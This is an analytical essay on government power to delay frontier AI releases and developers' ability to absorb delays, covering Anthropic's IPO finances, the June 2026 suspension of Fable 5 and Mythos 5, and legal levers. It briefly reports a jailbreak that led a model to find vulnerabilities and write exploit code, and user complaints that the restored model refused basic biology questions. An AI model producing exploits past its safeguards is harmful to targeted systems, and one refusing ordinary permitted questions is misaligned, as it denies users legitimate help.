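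Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

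Even without a federal law, pressure on individual states has sometimes worked. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's AI company. The privacy group says the new version removes many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans failed in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. He plans to bring the bill back. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

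The main effort in Congress now comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the override. A narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate that day in which the two sides still disagreed about what Congress should do. No federal law had yet overridden the states' AI laws.

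Pre-emption might not protect the companies from the delays that Ball fears. The FRONTIER Act could give them the single national standard they want, but the state duties it would displace mostly concern disclosure and auditing. The bill would also give federal officials a new power over releases, and so a clearer legal way to stop the companies. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

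### Waiting until the danger is clearer

Some people who think governments may eventually need strong powers over AI advise them to avoid strict rules for now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to spend almost any amount of money so that they can regulate well later. They assume that AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its capabilities or risks. They also assume that a technology with AI's military uses will need some official oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years.

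They would have companies report to the government on their most advanced models, publish safety policies and submit to audits. They would also expand government testing and protect employees who report dangers. They say the burden can be very small, and cite an abandoned federal proposal under which about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

They distrust detailed early rules because lawmakers are bad at predicting technology. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the leading systems of the time.

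Barnett's point about dependence is a serious problem for this strategy, because the government may become less willing to act as it becomes more able to. Suppose a halt would cost the economy $50 billion today, and the cost doubles every year as people come to rely on AI. After three years, a halt would cost $400 billion. Even if good preparation let officials design a narrower restriction at half the cost, it would still cost $200 billion, four times as much as a halt today, and they would need much stronger evidence of danger to justify it. Winter and Bullock warn that a government which starts preparing only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. But their concern is the time needed to hire experts and set up institutions, and more preparation does not solve a lack of political will.

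The strategy could still work despite this problem. A well-informed government could hold back one dangerous new model and leave existing ones alone, which would avoid most of the disruption to users. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous capability. If Congress adopted such a rule early, the delay would begin automatically unless officials stopped it, so they would not need the nerve to impose one in a crisis. Congress could repeal the rule, but the obstacles that now make it hard to pass new laws against the companies' wishes would also make repeal hard.

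Barnett wants governments to act early, but most of his recommendations also prepare for a halt without imposing one. He would have governments track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated among a few suppliers and learn to monitor how the chips are used. He differs in accepting some cost to business now, for example by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers. His argument therefore counts most against a government that gathers information and leaves every hard decision until later.

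### What would count against the skeptic

The prediction that governments will give way would be wrong if officials imposed a costly delay and kept it in place. The restrictions of June 2026 ended within weeks, so they can't show that officials would do this. A better test would be a restriction that kept a finished model off the market for longer than its release window, while the company lost income and its investors asked the government to relent.

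A short delay supports the skeptic only if officials lifted the restriction while the original danger remained. If the company had already fixed the fault that worried them, officials did not give way by allowing the release.

Chip exports may provide an indirect test sooner. If Congress permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, and keeps the ban despite Nvidia's lobbying and any fall in its share price, officials will have shown that they can deny a leading AI company a large market. But a ban would still be easier for officials than blocking a model at home, because they could present it as a way to win the AI race with China.

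## How much delay the companies could afford

A company with enough money can wait for officials to change their minds. Anthropic's prospectus contains accounts that can be used to estimate how long it could wait. The company filed the prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Its shares began trading on November 19.

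### Anthropic's income and its reported loss

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million. Some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and Zvi estimates that the company's cash flow for the half-year was positive $3.9 billion.

The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes become more valuable as the company does, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion in return for the right to 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the note is worth $5 billion,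 and the accounts show a $4 billion loss although no money has left the company. The loss falls on the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the business. A restriction that cut the company's value would produce an accounting gain, so the net loss is a poor guide to how much delay Anthropic could afford.

The operating figures are more useful. Some of those below come from subtracting one published total from another.

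| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Zvi thinks the company had fallen behind on the quality of its models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about quality, losing its lead for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth sharply, but the company still added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, it also had more demand than it could serve, which would have softened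 the loss of some customers.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its November 2 S-1 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. About half of that, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

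The largest contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them:

| Supplier | Commitment | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Mostly none, unless the supplier seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | None, unless Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly none, unless the supplier seriously breaks the contract |
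| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than their contract's minimum, it must pay the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. The only exception Mint mentions is a breach by Amazon, so a government ban on Anthropic's models would apparently not release Anthropic from the contract.

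However, Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays this money only as Google, Amazon and Microsoft deliver the capacity. Another $213.8 billion of arrangements either depend on the supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027.

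Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that in June it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If a restriction drove away even a few large customers, Anthropic could lose a noticeable part of its revenue and still owe its suppliers the same amount.

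### How long the cash would last

The following calculation estimates when Anthropic would run out of money if its income stopped growing while its commitments fell due. It rests on these assumptions:

1. Anthropic starts with $211.3 billion. It held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on September 30, and its share sale brought in about $79.4 billion before fees, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.
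2. Revenue stays at its third-quarter level, which is $67.8 billion a year.
3. Costs other than computing also stay at their third-quarter level, about $22.6 billion a year. This leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for the company's donation program, which used no cash.
4. Computing costs equal the commitments that fall due. They are $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. The other $377.7 billion due by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over the remaining 39 months, at $116.2 billion a year.
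5. Anthropic cancels no contracts, rents out no spare machines, raises no more money and makes no new commitments.

In the first year, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion and pay out $92.4 billion, a shortfall of $24.6 billion. The shortfall would grow to $71.0 billion in the second year. The table also shows two harsher cases, in which revenue immediately halves or stops and the company saves nothing on its other costs.

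| Revenue | Cash left after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | $199 billion | $187 billion | $116 billion | May 2030 |
| Halves | $182 billion | $153 billion | $48 billion | March 2029 |
| Stops | $165 billion | $119 billion | None | August 2028 |

With no sales, Anthropic could pay its bills for about 22 months. Losing all sales would be much harsher than the restrictions of June 2026, which left its older models on the market. If a ban stopped all of Anthropic's sales for six months and they then returned at once to their former level, the ban would cost it $33.9 billion, about a sixth of its starting cash. Ball's forecast that the government's approach would break the industry within three to six months therefore looks wrong for Anthropic, at least if "break" means running out of cash.

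Some of the assumptions are too harsh. Payments will probably rise each year instead of jumping straight to a constant level, so more of the bill should come due after the second year. Leaving both SpaceXAI contracts would save up to $37 billion a year, about half of the second-year shortfall if revenue stayed flat. Elon Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). He might withdraw the offer if the whole industry were restricted, because SpaceX would then have trouble finding another tenant.

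Anthropic also has money that the calculation leaves out, because seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares. *Anthropic peilt 1,4 Billionen US-Dollar Bewertung an* (Gerke, 2026) describes this purchase as separate from the public sale, while Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* counts it as part of the sale. Gerke is probably right, because the 980 million voting shares in the public sale, at $83 each, account for the whole $81.3 billion.

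The first-year bill is also uncertain. CNN Chile puts it at $69.8 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors puts it at $45.8 billion for the same twelve months, perhaps because Cape Fear counts fewer contracts. If the lower figure is right and revenue stays flat, Anthropic would almost break even in the first year.

The calculation also overstates how long Anthropic could withstand a restriction, because it assumes that nobody would react until the money ran out. By the second year, the company would be paying about three times its third-quarter rate for computing while earning the same revenue. Its directors would expect this and stop signing new contracts, and investors would probably value the company at much less. Anthropic states in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A long restriction could therefore slow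 the company's growth well before it threatened the company's survival.

A government that wanted to put financial pressure on Anthropic would have had far more effect before the fundraising of 2026. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. That is less than a tenth of what it had after its share sale. Without the money from that sale, its cash would last about 30 months if revenue stayed flat, or 15 months with no revenue.

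Investors supplied that money after seeing from the June restrictions what officials could do. They ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, Asianet Newsable reports. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and its value was about $2 trillion after the first day's trading began (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Investors may have demanded some discount for political risk, but the company could still raise capital.

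### Political costs outside the calculation

Politics could cost Anthropic money in ways other than restrictions on sales. The company warns investors about taxes aimed at AI and copyright disputes over training material, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also warns that a catastrophe involving AI could bring damages claims and harm its reputation. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, claiming that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

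A 5% tax on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter level, would cost the company $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic could keep selling its newest models, which a delay would prevent, and might pass some of the cost on to customers. But the tax would continue for as long as the law did, while a company can recover from a delay once the model is on sale. After ten years at the same revenue, the tax would have cost as much as a six-month ban on all sales.

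Risk warnings are weak evidence of what will happen, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing almost anything that might lower the share price. Zvi regards most of what is in such filings as boilerplate, but the warning about product releases is more specific. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in an earlier draft reviewed by Reuters that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This supports Ball's claim that release dates matter, although overlapping releases also make it easier to recover from a single delay.

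Anthropic's own safety policy could also constrain it. The company said in the November 2 amendment that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of AI greatly speeding up progress. Rijo explains that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. The company wrote those rules and can change them, so they constrain it less than a government order would.

### OpenAI

OpenAI appears to be less able to withstand a delay, though the evidence is older and less reliable. Its unfiled accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them.

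The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had about $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about −122%, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If both figures are right, the company lost about $7 billion in three months. A year of losses at that rate would use up about $28 billion, and a year with no revenue and no cost cuts would use up about $51 billion. The figures are unaudited, and OpenAI may define its margin differently from Anthropic. It would also be unwise to assume that OpenAI's results stayed the same after the first quarter, because Anthropic's changed so much between then and the third.

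OpenAI also can't yet raise money by selling shares to the public, and Asianet Newsable does not expect it to list before 2027. Until it lists, it has to persuade private investors and suppliers to cover its losses, and a release blocked during those negotiations would come at a bad time. Existing backers would have a strong reason to pay for a few months of delay, since refusing could destroy the value of their stakes. They would have less reason if they expected the restriction to last or thought a rival would take OpenAI's customers in the meantime.

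### The large technology firms and the builders

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could withstand the longest delays because they have other businesses. Cutting spending on capital projects by 2.5% would have closed the cash shortfall that they and Oracle ran in the first nine months of 2026. The four could not cut every project at short notice, and they would still have to compete with one another, but none of them needs to start selling a particular AI model to pay this year's bills.

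Cloud companies could still lose money when a government restricts a developer that depends on them. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and built a data center campus for its models, Mint reports. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If officials blocked Anthropic's models, these firms could lose some of their reseller fees, and their shares in Anthropic would probably fall in value. But the rent at stake is small for Amazon, since the $110 billion minimum averages about $11 billion a year, compared with planned capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026.

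A builder that has borrowed to finance a data center may have much less time. Suppose it spends $10 billion on a building and its chips, and borrows $8 billion of that at 8% interest, so that it owes $640 million a year in interest. If the tenant can't pay, a $500 million reserve would cover the interest for a little over nine months, even if the idle building cost nothing to run. The builder could go bankrupt while its tenant was still negotiating with the government.

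In that case, the tenant would usually have run out of cash before it stopped paying, and Anthropic is far from running out. Builders still waiting for financing are in more immediate danger. If lenders feared a long restriction, they might refuse to finance the projects behind the $213.8 billion of conditional arrangements. The builders would then lose their contracts, and Anthropic would owe less but have fewer machines.

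SpaceX has a similar problem because it is also a borrower, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, and it would lose about $3.1 billion a month if Anthropic left after taking all the capacity.

### Delays the companies chose

AI companies delayed some of their own work in 2026, which is a little evidence of how much delay hurts them. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, even as it was struggling to meet demand for Claude, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

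The published results do not show the cost of that decision separately. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity and the charge for its donation program. If a company is short of machines, a training delay may save money at first, because the company can use those machines to serve customers instead, but it costs money months later, when the new model is late.

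Anthropic kept selling better or cheaper models while at least one more powerful model was waiting for release. In September it released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1, which it said cost about 25% less for typical work than Fable 5. Gerke reports that the company presented Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November.

OpenAI also paused training during the year and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't calculate what this cost without public accounts. OpenAI could still sell its older models, so the loss would be the extra profit GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned, plus any spending on it that OpenAI couldn't put to use elsewhere.

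These cases show that developers can delay some work without an obvious financial crisis, but not that a delay imposed by a government would do as little financial damage. A company that delays its own model can choose one it can spare, release something else, and resume when it is ready. Officials might block the model that matters most to the company's income and refuse to say when they will decide.

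### Why the companies want to slow down together

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, urged AI companies around the world to slow development. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Anthropic will not carry out most of this plan on its own. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants the rest to apply across the industry. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense because of the competition, according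 to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

A hypothetical example with two equal companies shows why each might want a slowdown but refuse to go first. The numbers are one company's gains in billions of dollars, including the value it places on a lower risk of catastrophe.

| | The rival slows down | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 12 | 2 |
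| **The company continues** | 16 | 10 |

Both companies would prefer a joint slowdown, worth 12 to each, to a race, worth 10 to each. But if only one slows down, the other can take its customers and get 16, leaving the first with 2. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 10.

An agreement with a penalty for continuing could change this. With a $5 billion penalty, a company whose rival slowed down would gain $12 billion by slowing down too and $11 billion by continuing, so it would slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same. If it expected its rival to continue, it would still gain more by continuing ($5 billion) than by slowing down ($2 billion). A $9 billion penalty would make slowing down the better choice in both cases. The companies therefore need either a severe penalty or a reliable way to check on each other, and a voluntary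 agreement might provide neither.

Like any delay of the same length, a joint slowdown would postpone the companies' income from new models while they kept paying for computing capacity. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is about as long as the periods in the stress calculation, which suggests that Anthropic could afford it. If its revenue stayed level, Anthropic would have about $116 billion left after two years. It might have more, because new customers could still buy the existing models while development slowed.

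A rival with less cash might suspect Anthropic of proposing a pause that Anthropic could survive more easily. Amodei published the essay six weeks before his company filed its prospectus, and a slower race would reduce the risk that a competitor overtook it during the share sale. Other companies therefore have a reason to ask who would pay for their unused machines before they agree to slow down. Amodei's safety argument could still be right, and Anthropic had already warned about the dangers of AI for years.

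Anthropic's shareholders would have little power to prevent a slowdown. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors. The company's legal form also requires it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. But Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft the same minimum payments under its supply contracts, whether it chose to pause or a government forced it to.

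## Whether governments can stop or limit a release

A restriction can use up a developer's cash only if officials can impose it and keep it in force. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two newest models off the market worldwide within hours by sending the company a letter. This is the closest any official act has come to testing Ball's argument. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and most other legal powers over AI models work more slowly or only require companies to report what they do.

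### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners that used it to defend computer systems.

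On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

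The order therefore affected many more people than it named. Customers with only American staff also lost Fable 5, and some businesses may not have known they depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools and sales software that automatically sent requests to the suspended models. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving its American customers. Such checks would make another such order less expensive for the company, but they might also make officials more willing to issue one.

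The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The partners were more than 100 American institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from July 1. In the second half of July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

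### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Officials were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that he resisted.

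In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the method as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for only one kind of request. It thought no developer could prevent every such trick, so withdrawing models on this basis would halt nearly all frontier releases.

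Anthropic then tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this capability from attackers.

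The comparison is specific enough for others to check, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The comparison also covers only the Amazon report, not the suspicion about a group linked to China. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had withdrawn a product whose safeguards its own researchers rated highly.

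### The terms of return

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarizes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

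Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier makes the product less useful, because it also stops more coding requests that are harmless and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government early access, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity.

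Officials lifted the order after Anthropic had dealt with the fault that worried them, so they did not clearly back down. It is also unclear whether they would have held out, because Anthropic settled quickly. The company was preparing to sell shares, and Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have disrupted the sale. The terms look more like hold-up, because the government used its power over two finished models to win commitments about models that Anthropic had not yet built.

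Others pressed the government too. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asking for the legal and technical basis of the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and a customer sued on June 23. It is hard to know how much the letter or the lawsuit mattered compared with Anthropic's daily talks with officials.

### Doubtful law with an immediate effect

Export controls are rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular item. The department cited its power to impose interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security, and its power over items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

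Lawyers raised three main objections:

1. **The model may not be a controlled item.** The rules cover "technology", meaning information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item.
2. **Using a model may not be an export.** The department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as a service, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Somebody who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but never sees the numerical parameters that make up the model.
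3. **The order covered too many people.** The military intelligence rule concerns a list of countries that includes China and Russia. The order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The government's best reply to the second objection is that a foreign company could extract some of the technology without receiving the model. It could do this through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers to enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can work backward from the program to something like its source code.

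*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and a model that could help foreigners attack computer systems is the kind of product they are meant to control. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the law's wording covers remote use. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over such use, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

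A company would still find the order hard to challenge in court. Congress has exempted export controls from much of the usual court review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little practical reason for a court to decide the case.

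An order with a doubtful legal basis was enough to stop a release, because Anthropic obeyed first and negotiated afterward. Defying the order or waiting months for a judgment would have made little sense with the release window already running. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

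### The request to OpenAI

The US government limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by request, without ordering the company to comply. An executive order of June 2 had let developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that officials then asked OpenAI to stagger the release and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the process was not "optimal". The restrictions had ended by July 8, at most 12 days after they began.

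OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut down a competitor's models after that competitor reportedly declined a request to withdraw one of them. A request can delay a model only as long as the company cooperates, but it gives the company no order to challenge in court, so officials may find requests more useful than letters like the one Anthropic received.

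If a model's premium halves about every 83 days, as in the earlier example, a full 30-day review would cost the company about 22% of the premium. The loss would be much smaller if the testing overlapped with the company's own preparations.

### What the suspension did to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's reported run rate rose by 38%, from more than $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, even though the government had suspended its best models in between. This is good evidence that a large developer can survive a short ban on new models. It is much weaker evidence of how much money Anthropic lost.

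Fable 5 had been back for a month by the end of July, so the run rate then would not reflect sales lost in June. Second-quarter revenue would, but even a substantial loss could be hard to see there. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If the suspended models would have increased sales by a tenth, the ban cost about $245 million, or 2% of the quarter's $11.6 billion in revenue.

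The circumstances also made this ban easier to survive than many others would be:

- Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic kept some of the revenue that Fable 5 would have brought in.
- Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few businesses could have come to rely on it.
- Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could use the machines for other customers.
- The government was holding back GPT-5.6 for part of the same period, which gave dissatisfied customers one fewer alternative.

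Anthropic's growth slowed soon afterward. A run rate of $65 billion implies sales of about $5.4 billion in July. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion a month for August and September, only 7% more than in July. The ban may have contributed, if it made customers wary of depending on one supplier. But Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models, and the more restrictive version of Fable 5 that returned in July could also have put users off. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

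They also can't show what would happen if officials blocked all of Anthropic's models or kept its best one off the market for six months. Figures for each model would help by showing how quickly Fable 5's sales grew after July 1 and whether sales of Opus 4.8 rose while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### Other powers to hold back a model

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It was the first to do so worldwide, but an earlier order in Italy had led to a suspension within that country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had made changes that satisfied the regulator.

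Officials and courts now have several ways to hold back a model, or at least some uses of it:

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | How long it can last | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A claimed threat to national security | Until the department lifts them | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
| Government request | Officials ask and the company decides | Concern about a new model | As long as the company agrees | None, as there is no order |
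| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the act or a serious risk across the EU | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Federal Trade Commission action | The commission, or a judge if it wants a quick halt | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Often years | Federal courts |
| Private lawsuit | A judge | A likely breach of law, with harm that money can't repair | Until trial, or permanently | A higher court |
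| Professional licensing | State lawmakers and licensing agencies | Use of AI for a reserved task | Until the law changes | State courts |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest of these powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold talks with the developer, which can offer binding commitments instead. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

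A developer does not need the commission's approval before it releases a model, so this power is more likely to interrupt sales than to delay a launch. The commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and evaluation and talks would be slow compared with a letter that takes effect the same evening. The power also covers only the EU market. But an EU withdrawal could last longer than the June ban, because a court challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

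The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, has no general power to approve AI models. It can act against a company that deceives customers or harms them unfairly, and it can ask a judge to halt the conduct while the case is pending. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A similar order could ban one use of a frontier model, but banning the whole model would go far beyond that case.

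Judges can stop a product faster than most regulators can. A federal judge can issue an emergency order within days. If the judge has not heard the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days, with one possible extension. To get a longer halt before trial, a plaintiff usually has to show that they will probably win and that they would suffer harm that money could not repair. That is difficult when the complaint is about lost income or copyright, so most successful lawsuits would end in payment. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and kept selling Claude throughout.

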